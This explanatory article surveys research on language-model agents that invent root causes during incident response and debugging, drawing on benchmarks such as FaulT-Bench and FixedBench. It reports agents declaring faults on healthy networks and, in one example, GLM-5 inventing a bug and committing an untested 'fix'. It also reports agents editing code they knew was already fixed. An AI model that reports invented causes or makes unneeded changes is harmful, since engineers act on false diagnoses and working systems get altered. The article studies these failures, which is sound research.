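# Language models inventing root causes in incident response and debugging

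## What counts as an invented root cause

A root cause is the fault that started a failure, such as an expired certificate that makes a website unreachable or a mistyped setting that makes a payment system reject every card. Engineers look for it because a failure tends to come back if its root cause isn't fixed. They now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of that search. The models process a failing service's records or a misbehaving program's source code and produce an explanation. Some of these explanations contain an invented cause, meaning a stated cause that either did not occur or occurred but did not produce the failure.

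### From alert to diagnosis

A company that runs an online service keeps an engineer on call, reachable and ready to act throughout a shift. Monitoring software measures the service continuously and sends an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit. A page is an alert urgent enough to interrupt the engineer. An incident is an event in which the service fails or degrades and someone must respond. *On-Call*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, Google's name for the work of keeping services running), gives five minutes as a realistic response time for a network outage that costs revenue, and thirty minutes for a stuck order-processing system. Most alerts at Google come with a playbook, which contains instructions and debugging suggestions, and an engineer who gets stuck escalates to somebody else.

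Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to get the service working as well as it can before following their instinct to look for the root cause. For instance, they might divert traffic from a broken cluster of machines to a healthy one. Users may then notice no further problems, even though the cause is still unknown.

To diagnose the problem, the engineer relies on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. Logs are lines of text about individual events. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory in use or errors per minute. A trace follows one request from service to service and shows where it slowed down or failed. None of these contains a cause. A log can show that a database refused a connection at 03:12, and a metric can show that its memory filled up at 03:10, but somebody has to infer whether the full memory led to the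 refusal and then test that inference.

Google describes the testing as a loop. The engineer lists causes that would explain the telemetry, then compares each with the state of the system, or changes the system in a controlled way and observes the result. Suppose an application cannot reach its database, either because the network between them is down or because the database is refusing connections. A successful login with the application's own credentials rules out the refusal, and a ping (a test message that asks a machine to answer) may rule out the network failure. Even a simple test like a ping can mislead, because a firewall may block it from the engineer's workstation but allow traffic from the application's machine.

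In a case from the same chapter, a customer's app slowed almost tenfold, and the customer wondered whether Google had changed its platform. The engineers could quickly rule out the common causes. A traffic spike had been brief while the slowness went on for days, the last releases had finished days before it began, and no other app on the same infrastructure had slowed.

Root-cause analysis means working back from a symptom to the fault that produced it. It ends in a claim with several parts. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested language models on failures recorded in two cloud applications and asked the models to identify the component at fault, the type of fault and the path along which it spread. In a real incident, the team then writes a postmortem, an account of what broke and how to prevent a repeat.

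### Where language models come in

In the lightest use, an engineer asks a chat assistant a question in plain English and decides what to do with the answer. Google's engineers can do this from the command line, according to *AI in SRE*, a company white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

An agent carries out more of the investigation itself. It is a language model that calls tools in a loop and processes their results before it answers. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools and sets the limits. One such system at Google intercepts an alert before it reaches a human, spends about two minutes collecting recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and attaches the findings. Another gives the engineer one likely cause with steps for checking it, and Google measured a 10% cut in the average time to mitigate an incident from that help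 alone. A system called AI Operator acts as first responder. It applies remedies for minor incidents by itself, needs a human's approval for critical operations, and hands over to a human when it cannot identify the root cause.

Ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code, not just specialized products, can already investigate problems in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, according to *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the company NeuBird has launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander, a role normally held by the person who coordinates the response.

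Automatic bug fixers take a bug report and produce a code change. Microsoft combines investigation with repair. Its investigating agent opens an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its coding assistant Copilot proposes a patch. Separately, outsiders send software projects reports of security holes they believe they have found, many of them now with a model's help, and maintainers can use models to sort these reports.

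These tools are widely used. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which makes monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, and 56% cannot measure the quality of the output. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the company's agent runs on more than 3,000 internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, with up to half of them resolved without a human. Both companies sell such tools, and an incident can be resolved without anyone finding its cause, for example by restarting a server. In a NeuBird survey summarised by Carrier Management (2026), 74% of executives but only 39% of practitioners said that their organisation actively used AI for incident management.

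A wrong explanation does more harm once an agent can act on it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders everywhere. Hochstein expects this to work for many incidents, until an agent makes a failure it cannot handle worse. People will then arrive late to a system that contains both the original fault and the failed repairs. In a question-and-answer session published as *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs favours giving AI read-only access during incidents. She adds that bad predictions from AI harm responders' performance much more than good ones improve it.

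### Four kinds of error

Invented causes take several forms, and a check that catches one can miss another.

- A fault that never existed: users report that their gateway keeps dropping out, the gateway answers every ping, and the model still reports a failing router port.
- A fault already fixed: a bug report describes a crash that last month's patch removed, and the model explains the crash and rewrites working code to cure it.
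- A real fault with the wrong cause: a routing program has stopped on one router, and the model attributes the outage to a healthy switch nearer the users.
- The right component with the wrong mechanism: a router lacks a route to part of the network, and the model reports that its link has failed.

The network examples are adapted from scenarios in *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), a set of trouble tickets, many of which are wrong. In the original scenarios, the human reporter makes the mistaken claim about the switch or the link, and an agent commits the error only by repeating that claim.

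If the fault never existed or is already gone, the right response is abstention, which means declining to name a cause or change any code. Reporting a fault in a healthy system is over-diagnosis. The gateway ticket is a false-premise report, meaning it asserts a fault that doesn't exist, and a few pings are enough to show this. When a bug was real but has been fixed, old logs and honest users still support the report, and only a test on the current version of the program shows that the bug is gone.

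A wrong answer is harder to spot when something really is broken, because part of the answer is true. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that the model is superhuman at observing logs and traces but still struggles to separate causation from correlation. During an outage, many things go wrong within the same few minutes, and most of them are consequences of the original fault.

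Wrong mechanisms are the easiest errors to miss. Riddell and colleagues scored the location and the type of fault separately. On one of their datasets, with all the alerts supplied at once, Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024, put the right component at the top of its list in 35% of cases but got both the component and the fault type right in only 25%. So in more than a quarter of the cases where it named the right component, it gave the wrong type of fault. Today's leading models are far stronger, and the percentages matter less than the scoring method. A test that checked only the component would have marked all 35% as correct, even though the wrong fault type can lead an engineer to the wrong fix, such as replacing a router's cable when the problem is a missing route.

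### The dispute over the term "root cause"

Many people who study outages dislike the phrase "root cause" because large systems have spare parts and safeguards, so serious failures tend to need several faults together. Google concedes much of this in the same chapter that explains how to look for a root cause. Several factors may jointly cause a failure that none of them would cause alone, and the system may also have to be in a particular state before it can fail. Engineers often have to settle for probable causes, because reproducing the failure on a live service would be too difficult or would cause more downtime. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* accordingly calls for "all root causes" of an event.

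An outage can have several causes, so more than one answer can be right. Suppose a program fails after a new release doubles its memory use, a sale brings in three times the usual traffic, and the backup server that should take over has been off for a month. An engineer who blames the release and a colleague who blames the missing backup are both right, and a marking scheme that accepted only one of these answers would be unfair. But an engineer who blames the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, is wrong if the logs show that every lookup succeeded.

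A stated root cause is invented if telemetry, a direct probe, or a controlled fault injection contradicts it. For example, if a model blames a dead gateway but the gateway answers a ping, the cause is invented. In a fault injection, researchers introduce a known fault into a working copy of a system, confirm that it took effect, and compare the model's diagnosis with that fault, which serves as the ground truth (the known correct answer). They can also introduce no fault and check whether the model reports one anyway.

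On a live service, the nearest equivalent is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the symptom goes away. This test works for joint causes. If the outage needed both the new release and the missing backup, either rolling back the release or switching on the backup ends it. The test fails when two faults are each enough to bring the service down, because removing only one leaves the symptom in place.

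A plausible cause that nobody has tested is a grey area in the definition. It is a guess that may turn out to be true, and the error lies in presenting it as a finding. Fault injection makes the root cause known, but researchers tend to inject one fault at a time, while real outages often have no single root cause. Good results on injected faults are therefore weaker evidence about failures with several interacting causes.

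### Sensitivity and specificity

A model that examines a network or a program can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Evaluators can measure these two errors separately, as doctors do for medical tests that miss a disease or find one in a healthy patient.

| | Something is broken | Nothing is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a fault | Fault found | Over-diagnosis |
| Model reports no fault | Missed fault | Correct abstention |

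Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the model finds. Specificity is the share of healthy systems for which it correctly abstains from a diagnosis. Explaining a fault that never existed, or one already fixed, is an over-diagnosis and lowers specificity. A wrong cause or mechanism for a real fault still counts as a fault found if the scorer checks only whether the model reported one. A stricter scorer compares the stated cause with the ground truth and counts a mismatch as a miss.

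If all 100 cases in a test set contain a fault, specificity is undefined because there are no healthy systems to count. Two models that each find 90 of the faults get the same score, even if one would leave 95 out of 100 healthy systems alone and the other only 20. A program that answered "there is a fault" to every input would have perfect sensitivity under the lenient scorer. The strict scorer would require it to name the right fault, but would still never penalise it for being unable to answer that nothing is wrong.

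Many tests have assumed that there is always a fault to find. Riddell and colleagues used 300 cases that all contained a fault, and their instructions called for a ranked list of fault hypotheses, with no option to report that nothing was wrong. Tseng and colleagues found the same assumption in earlier network benchmarks, so they included healthy networks in theirs.

The omission matters because much of what reaches an on-call engineer needs no repair. In NeuBird's survey, according to Carrier Management, 57% of respondents said that fewer than 30% of their alerts were actionable. An alert that needs no action is not always false, so this is only a rough guide to the base rate, the share of incoming reports or alerts that concern a real fault. The lower the base rate, the more often the right answer is that nothing is broken, but that answer is never right in a test set made up entirely of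 faults.

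## Trouble tickets about networks that are working

FaulT-Bench, the set of trouble tickets that Tseng and colleagues published in August 2026, has 200 scenarios. In 80 of them the ticket accurately describes a real fault, and in 72 it reports a fault on a healthy network. The other 48 contain a real fault that the reporter gets wrong. In 24 of these the reporter blames a healthy device, and in the other 24 the reporter points near the fault but gives the wrong cause.

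The agents did well whenever something was broken, even when the ticket was misleading. On healthy networks, they reported a fault in 17% of the runs they answered. When the tickets were also vague, that rose to 47%.

### How the test works

Each scenario runs on one of eight small networks, five of which Tseng and colleagues rebuilt from practice labs that network engineers had posted online. The networks run in Kathará, an emulator that gives each device its own container, an isolated environment on one computer with its own software and connections. The routers run FRRouting, a real routing program, and the hosts (the computers that use the network) run ordinary Linux. Only the hardware and cables are virtual, so an agent that pings a machine gets its reply from real networking software.

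When a scenario includes a fault, the harness injects it and then runs commands on the affected devices to confirm it is there.

An older benchmark shows why that confirmation matters. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced NIKA, which was built on the same emulator and is meant to put a fault in every incident. But Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) found in *SADE* that NIKA's software sometimes failed to install the fault. The answer key still listed it, so an agent that correctly found nothing wrong lost marks. In 39 development runs with the original software, the *SADE* agent got the lowest score, 1 out of 5, 17 times. After the researchers made sure the faults were really there, it scored 5 in all 39.

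An agent in FaulT-Bench starts with the ticket and an overview of the devices and how they connect. It doesn't get the configuration files, so it has to probe each device to find out how it is set up. It has 22 tools, adapted from NIKA's, which can test connections, show routing tables, query services, run shell commands and collect telemetry. The agent has 20 turns to submit an answer that states whether there is an anomaly, which device is at fault, what the root cause is and how to fix it. A turn is one call to the language model, which can request several tool calls at once. If the agent runs out of turns before submitting an answer, the run counts as unanswered.

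Tseng and colleagues compared three agents:

- ReAct, the agent supplied with NIKA, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.
- Claude Code runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has nothing but the 22 tools.
- SADE, their own agent, also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It adds a set of diagnostic playbooks and helper scripts.

Because SADE and Claude Code share a model and tools, a difference between them should come mainly from the playbooks and scripts.

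Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges each answer against the ground truth. The main score is

outcome = 0.7 × diagnostic accuracy + 0.3 × explanation quality.

In one scenario the harness changes the netmask of a computer called pc1. A netmask determines which addresses a computer treats as local, and the new one puts pc1's gateway outside that range, so pc1 can't reach the gateway. An answer that identifies both pc1 and the netmask gets the full 0.7 for accuracy. If it also explains that the gateway is now outside the local range, it gets the other 0.3. An incorrect diagnosis can't score above 0.3, however well the agent explains it.

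### Misleading tickets about real faults

Each agent ran all 200 scenarios three times, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table shows average outcome scores for the runs that ended in an answer.

| What the ticket contains | Scenarios | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report of a real fault | 80 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| Real fault, wrong device blamed | 24 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
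| Real fault, wrong cause given | 24 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
| Fault that does not exist | 72 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

Tickets that blamed the wrong device did no harm on average, and tickets that gave the wrong cause did very little. This is because a stopped routing program or a missing route leaves symptoms that an agent can observe directly, and in the investigation logs, agents dropped the reporter's theory once they had seen those symptoms. The agents' proposed repairs were nearly as good as with accurate tickets.

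Results on real tickets are less reassuring, though the sample is much smaller. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. In six of them, the reporter had suggested a cause. In one of these, a truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The reporter had seen it briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the excess speed had switched off the truck's search for ground it couldn't drive on. A single agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 offered three hypotheses, and all of them followed the reporter in treating the incident as a braking problem. In another case where the reporter's theory was wrong, the same agent found the faulty function with its first hypothesis and took up the reporter's idea only in its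 third.

Two differences may account for the ramp case. The agents in FaulT-Bench could probe their networks, but the Volvo agent had only a recording of the drive, so it couldn't test the theory on the truck. The theory was also half right, since the truck had gone too fast. With so few cases, this is only a guess. Ignoring reporters altogether wouldn't help either. In a third Volvo incident, Seegers and colleagues used several agents and showed the reporter's theory to one of them, and only that agent produced an explanation that both human experts rated fully correct.

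### Faults reported on healthy networks

On the 72 healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered (51 of 210), ReAct in 16% (33 of 209) and Claude Code in 11% (21 of 198).

Claude Code's lead over ReAct shrinks to one run if unanswered runs count as failures. Each agent had 216 runs on healthy networks. Claude Code ran out of turns before answering in 18 of them, ReAct in 7 and SADE in 6. Claude Code correctly reported no fault in 177 runs, ReAct in 176 and SADE in 159.

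Suppose a helpdesk receives 100 tickets, only 30 of which concern a real fault, and an agent finds all 30. At SADE's rate, it would also report faults in about 17 of the other 70, so more than a third of its diagnoses would be invented. At Claude Code's rate, about a fifth would be. Both rates are for tickets that an experienced engineer might have written, with device names and a definite complaint.

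According to Tseng and colleagues, the logs show that the agents tested for the reported symptom and correctly found that it wasn't there. They then kept probing until they found a harmless condition that had been there all along, and reported it as the root cause. The condition was real, but the agents invented its connection to the complaint.

This makes the error hard to catch by reading the agent's argument. The judge also scored each run's reasoning on whether the agent had evidence for its claims, whether its conclusions followed, and whether it had covered the essential points. On the healthy networks, SADE had the most false alarms of the three agents but also the highest reasoning score (0.933, against 0.892 for Claude Code and 0.845 for ReAct). An engineer who checked SADE's observations would mostly find them correct.

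This also happens outside networks. *Causely* (2026) reports that two other agents described a nonexistent incident in 67% of their baseline runs on a healthy cloud application.

### Why the playbooks made it worse

SADE reported the most false faults on these tickets, although its makers had given it the most diagnostic knowledge. Its design suggests an explanation.

Tseng and colleagues built SADE to find faults that a quick check would miss. It begins by pinging every host from every other host. If all of them answer, it runs a deep scan of the links and basic settings, then routing, then the individual hosts, and finally services such as DNS. Once it has a symptom, it looks up which family of faults the symptom belongs to and loads the matching playbook. Each of the twelve playbooks lists known faults and the commands that confirm them. When the evidence matches an entry, SADE stops and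 submits that fault as its answer.

On NIKA this worked well. In one incident, all 70 connections that SADE tested were free of packet loss, yet a filter on one router was blocking the messages with which routers tell each other about routes. SADE went on to the deep scan and found the filter. ReAct blamed the DNS settings of a client computer, and Claude Code used up its turns without an answer. Over 523 incidents, SADE scored 0.77 for naming root causes and Claude Code, with the same underlying model, scored 0.55. (The measure is F1, which penalises missed causes as well as wrong ones.)

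But SADE is allowed to report "no anomaly" only after the deep scan. That rule makes sense on NIKA, where every incident is supposed to contain a fault. On a healthy network, the rule makes the agent run scripts that look for irregularities, even though every host has just answered. One script flags any device that lacks a default gateway, which handles traffic to destinations the device has no other route to. Some devices work well without one, and an agent trying to find a root cause could easily blame the missing gateway.

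The stopping rules are also lopsided, because an agent stops when it matches a known fault but runs another check after a clean result. Each extra check raises the chance of finding something odd. SADE has a playbook that describes normal behaviour, which it is supposed to consult before treating an observation as a symptom, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent false alarms.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a criterion for deciding from evidence that there is no fault. SADE's design supports this conclusion. Its playbooks specify in detail what would confirm each fault, but SADE can conclude that a network is healthy only when it has no symptoms left to check.

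### The same complaint in six wordings

Most people who report network trouble aren't network engineers. To test whether the way they write affects the diagnosis, Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five more ways without changing the networks. A "naive" reporter knows little about networks but is certain of the cause, and often demands a particular repair. A "novice" reporter knows equally little, apologises, and suggests no cause. The other three versions change one of these two in a controlled way.

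The tickets below are made up, but they follow the rules for the rewrites. In each one, router r1 is working and answers every ping from pc1.

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | Host pc1 (10.0.1.5) keeps losing its gateway. The port on r1 is failing. |
| Naive | The internet on pc1 keeps cutting out. It's r1, that box is broken. Replace it today. |
| Naive-unsure | The internet on pc1 keeps cutting out and it's urgent. It might be r1, but I'm not sure. |
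| Naive, no detail | The internet on my computer keeps cutting out and it's urgent. It might be one of the boxes, but I'm not sure. |
| Novice | Sorry to bother you, this may be my fault, but pc1 doesn't always seem to reach r1. |
| Novice-confident | pc1 keeps failing to reach r1. I need this fixed now. |

Each agent worked through each set of rewrites twice. The next table combines the results for all three agents. Identifiers are details that an agent can look up, such as addresses and device names.

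| Wording | Identifiers per ticket | Outcome | Over-diagnosis | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.2 | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Naive | 2.1 | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Novice | 1.9 | 0.675 | 31% | 11% |
| Novice-confident | 1.9 | 0.714 | 28% | 13% |
| Naive-unsure | 2.1 | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| Naive, no detail | 0.0 | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |

A ticket from a confident layperson who blamed the wrong thing led to as good a result as the standard ticket. A ticket from an apologetic layperson who blamed nothing in particular led to a much worse result, and the worst results came from reporters who were unsure and mentioned no device or address. Real tickets often contain little detail. Seegers and colleagues describe Volvo's as brief, often giving no more than a visible symptom, and say the recorded time can be several minutes late.

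The agents differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table below gives each agent's over-diagnosis rate, followed by the share of its runs that went unanswered.

| Agent and measure | Standard | Naive | Novice | Novice-confident | Naive-unsure | Naive, no detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE, over-diagnosis | 24% | 20% | 32% | 27% | 28% | 34% |
| Claude Code, over-diagnosis | 11% | 7% | 20% | 19% | 51% | 74% |
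| ReAct, over-diagnosis | 16% | 20% | 39% | 37% | 32% | 45% |
| SADE, unanswered | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Code, unanswered | 8% | 17% | 21% | 22% | 43% | 49% |
| ReAct, unanswered | 3% | 6% | 6% | 10% | 7% | 8% |

Claude Code did better than SADE and ReAct on standard tickets but far worse on tickets without detail. On those, it failed to answer about half of the time and usually reported a fault when it did answer, so it correctly reported a healthy network in only about 13% of its runs, compared with about 61% for SADE and 51% for ReAct.

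So the playbooks that produced extra false alarms on clear tickets seem to have prevented many on vague ones. This may be because SADE, unlike Claude Code, has a set order of checks and a point at which it may stop, even when the ticket gives no useful details. Claude Code had the same trouble on NIKA, where it left 80 of 523 incidents unanswered while SADE left 22.

SADE's false-alarm rate was the steadiest of the three, but it still ranged from 20% to 34% depending on the wording. Tseng and colleagues are therefore too generous when they regard its false alarms as a constant error that wording doesn't affect and that somebody could in principle calibrate away.

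### Does detail matter more than confidence?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the ticket contains anything the agent can check, not on how confident the reporter is, but their table supports only part of this claim.

Removing the reporter's certainty lowered the average outcome from 0.820 to 0.638, even though the tickets had as many identifiers as before. Removing the identifiers from these naive-unsure tickets then lowered it to 0.497, a smaller drop. The number of identifiers also doesn't predict the score very well across the table. Standard tickets have about 50% more identifiers than naive ones and get the same result.

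Elsewhere in the paper they offer a better explanation. On this view, certainty helps because it turns a vague complaint into a definite claim, which the agent can test against the live network and refute. The novice tickets fit this account. They name no cause for the agent to test, and the average outcome rose by just 0.039 when the rewrite changed only their tone, from apologetic to demanding.

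This explanation doesn't account for why the agents did so much worse when the reporter only suspected r1, since a few pings clear r1 just as quickly either way. Perhaps a reporter's certainty gives the agent a clear stopping point. If the reporter insists that r1 is broken and r1 turns out to be fine, the agent has dealt with the ticket. If the reporter only suspects r1, the agent still has to find out what's wrong after clearing it. It keeps looking, and in the logs, agents that keep looking at a healthy network tend to report a fault that doesn't exist. FaulT-Bench wasn't designed to test this idea, and the rewrite also removed the demand for a specific repair, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop came from the lost certainty alone.

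The large effect of certainty is also mostly an effect on one agent. Claude Code's average outcome fell from 0.911 to 0.486 when the reporter became unsure, while SADE's fell by only 0.075 and ReAct's by 0.119. Removing the identifiers as well lowered SADE's outcome by a further 0.101 and ReAct's by a further 0.156. The two changes also had about the same effect on over-diagnosis for SADE and ReAct, so detail and certainty seem to matter about equally for these agents. Claude Code did even worse with a hesitant guess than with no guess at all, since it scored 0.793 on the novice tickets. Three agents are too few to show whether that is a quirk of Claude Code or common to agents without a fixed procedure.

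It is surprising that the unsure reporters were the ones who hurt the models' performance in FaulT-Bench, given research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions and added a right or wrong opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways. The user's confidence was among the factors that swayed the models most, and users who admitted to being unsure were the least persuasive.

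The two findings are compatible because the situations differ. The models that Seo and colleagues tested had no tools and could only weigh the user's word against their own memory, so a firm assertion could change their answer. An agent on a network can check the network itself. A sycophantic model also makes a different error. It adopts the user's false answer, whereas the agents in FaulT-Bench mostly rejected the reporter's false answer and then supplied one of their own. A remedy for sycophancy, such as training a model to resist confident users, wouldn't necessarily stop agents from inventing false answers.

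### The cost of looking for nothing

Agents did the least work when the fault was real, averaging 13 to 18 tool calls to find it, report it and stop. On the tickets without detail, Claude Code made 30 tool calls per answered run, compared with 13 on accurate tickets about real faults, and it processed four times as much text as on those accurate tickets.

Unanswered runs cost even more, because the agent uses its whole allowance. Across the study, 366 of the 3,960 runs (9%) ended without an answer, and they accounted for 23% of the $1,525 that Tseng and colleagues spent. For Claude Code alone, unanswered runs accounted for 36% of the spending. They cost $1.07 on average, compared with $0.43 for answered ones.

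These sums are trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time. An unanswered ticket may also do less harm than an invented fault, because it won't lead anyone to replace a working router. But somebody still has to investigate the complaint from the beginning.

### How far the results carry

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. FaulT-Bench can't show whether these newer models over-diagnose less. Being better at finding faults doesn't guarantee this, since SADE was better at finding them but also raised more false alarms on the standard tickets.

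The judge is also a language model. In the Volvo study, two such judges and two human experts rated the same explanations. One judge gave the same score as an expert only 28% of the time, though it agreed with that expert about which cases the agents had solved. The experts also differed, with one accepting an explanation in 9 of the 12 cases and the other in 4. The outcome and reasoning scores are therefore somewhat uncertain, and the small gain from a confident tone is even less certain. Scores also varied between passes, by 0.5 or more for 8% of the combinations of agent and scenario. The over-diagnosis rates are more reliable because each answer has a yes-or-no field for whether there is an anomaly, and on these networks the correct entry is always no.

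Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves, because real helpdesk reports are hard to obtain, and started a new copy of the network for every run. An emulated network lacks the hardware faults and delayed telemetry of a real one, and probably has fewer harmless oddities for an agent to mistake for a cause. Larger networks would have more of these oddities. Wang and colleagues found that agents detected faults that were present about as often in networks of around 100 devices as in networks of around 11, but were worse at identifying the device and the cause in the larger networks.

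A test network that has just started has almost no history. On a real network, an agent could check whether an odd setting was already there last month, when nobody was complaining. If it was, the setting is unlikely to explain a problem that began this morning. Real networks also have intermittent faults, so a user whose connection keeps dropping may be right even though every ping currently succeeds. In FaulT-Bench the network is healthy throughout, so "nothing is wrong" is correct. On a real network, an agent could often say only that it found nothing wrong when it looked.

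## Bug reports about bugs already fixed

A bug report is usually easier to check than a complaint about a network. The agent has a copy of the program, so it can try to reproduce the bug by following the steps in the report and seeing whether the failure still happens. Many reports are out of date by the time anyone reads them. Someone may have already fixed the bug while working on something else or in response to an earlier report. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

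Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, to test whether the agents would notice. The agents made unneeded changes to the code in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction that explicitly allowed them to change nothing cut the rate to about 20% for one model and 12% for another, but it also made both models more likely to leave broken code unfixed.

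### How FixedBench works

The test, FixedBench, takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task in that set contains a real report, the code before the fix, the developers' fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Human engineers removed tasks with vague reports or unfair tests. Normally, an agent gets the report and the broken code, and succeeds if its patch (its changes to the code) makes the tests pass.

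FixedBench tests how agents respond to reports of bugs that have already been fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues picked 200 tasks at random, applied the developers' fix to each, and recorded it as the latest commit, the newest entry in the project's history. The agent still gets the original report, but it can discover that the bug is gone by running the example in the report or looking at the latest commit. The correct response is an empty patch. Agents may also edit comments and documentation or add tests, because a test for a fixed bug is useful, but any other code change counts as a failure.

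A common problem with public test sets is that a model may have memorised the answers during training. This design avoids that problem because the code already contains the fix, so memorising it doesn't help.

Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. None of the five models left the code unchanged in more than 67% of tasks.

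An earlier pilot used a partly different set of tasks, and ETH SRI, the Zurich laboratory that ran it, published some of the agents' work. One bug report concerned how Django, a web framework, opens a PostgreSQL database from the command line. GPT-5.4 mini edited the relevant file immediately, ran the file's test only afterwards, and submitted the change. In another task, GLM-5 discovered that an earlier commit had fixed the reported bug. It then invented a bug in unrelated code and committed a "fix" without checking whether this changed anything. The agents in FaulT-Bench made the same mistake as GLM-5 when they ruled out the router that the user had complained about and then blamed something else.

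### Four instructions

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four instructions on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | What the agent receives | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | The report and a request to edit the code to address it | 56.5% | 36.5% |
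| Reproduce | The report and an instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | The report and an instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it if it is still there, or else report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points. The gains from the abstain-or-fix instruction are too large to be chance, and so is the amount by which GPT-5.4 mini did worse with the reproduce instruction. The pilot found a similar pattern for that model, which abstained in 24% of tasks by default, 30% when told to reproduce the bug first, and 77% when also given the option to abstain.

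The abstain-or-fix instruction didn't lower the agents' success rate on ordinary bugs. On the original versions of the tasks, where nobody had tried to fix anything, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.5% with the instruction and 72.0% with the bare report. GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% with the instruction and 60.8% without it.

### Why reproducing the bug wasn't enough

It's surprising that the reproduce instruction didn't help, since an agent that tries to reproduce a fixed bug should find that it can't. To find out what Sonnet 4.6 had done in each run, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 runs, listed ten behaviours, and had GPT-5.4 label the remaining runs. About 80% of the labels GPT-5.4 assigned were correct when compared with their own, and it found 75% of those it should have assigned, so the counts below, converted from their percentages, are approximate.

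| Instruction | Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Recognised that the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 85 of 200 | 136 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Reproduce | 140 of 200 | 159 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Abstain or fix | 163 of 200 | 162 of 200 | 161 of 200 |

With the reproduce instruction, the agent recognised the fix in 23 more runs than with the bare report, but it left the code unchanged in only one more. In at least 28 runs, it recognised that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. With the abstain-or-fix instruction, it recognised the fix about as often but then nearly always left the code unchanged.

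Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's idea of success matters more than its ability to discover that the bug is gone. They use the term "action bias" for the underlying tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. The wording of the reproduce instruction supports their conclusion but also makes the test a little unfair to reproduction. After telling the agent to reproduce the bug, it continues, "Then fix the issue and verify the reproduction now fails." It doesn't cover the case where the bug won't reproduce, so an agent that follows it literally has to change something. The experiment therefore shows that a check does little good if the agent is told to make an edit whatever the result, but it doesn't show that reproduction is useless.

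With the bare report, in 52 of the 70 runs that ended in an unneeded edit, the agent never recognised that the bug was already fixed. It also checked less in those 70 runs than in the runs where it correctly abstained. It looked at the project's history in 31% of them, compared with 64%, and tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 30%, compared with 49%.

In 61 of the 70 runs, the agent fixed a problem that was similar to the reported one but that nobody had reported. In 33, it made a change that had no effect on the program's behaviour, although GPT-5.4 applied this label more readily than the human readers did. FixedBench counts every edit to the code as a failure and doesn't test whether it was an improvement, so some of the unreported problems may have been real.

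Agents add unneeded code in FixedBench when no code is needed, but they don't seem to do this in all their work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches from 18 models that had successfully fixed real bugs. Except for those from the Gemini Flash models, the patches contained about as little unneeded code as the developers' own.

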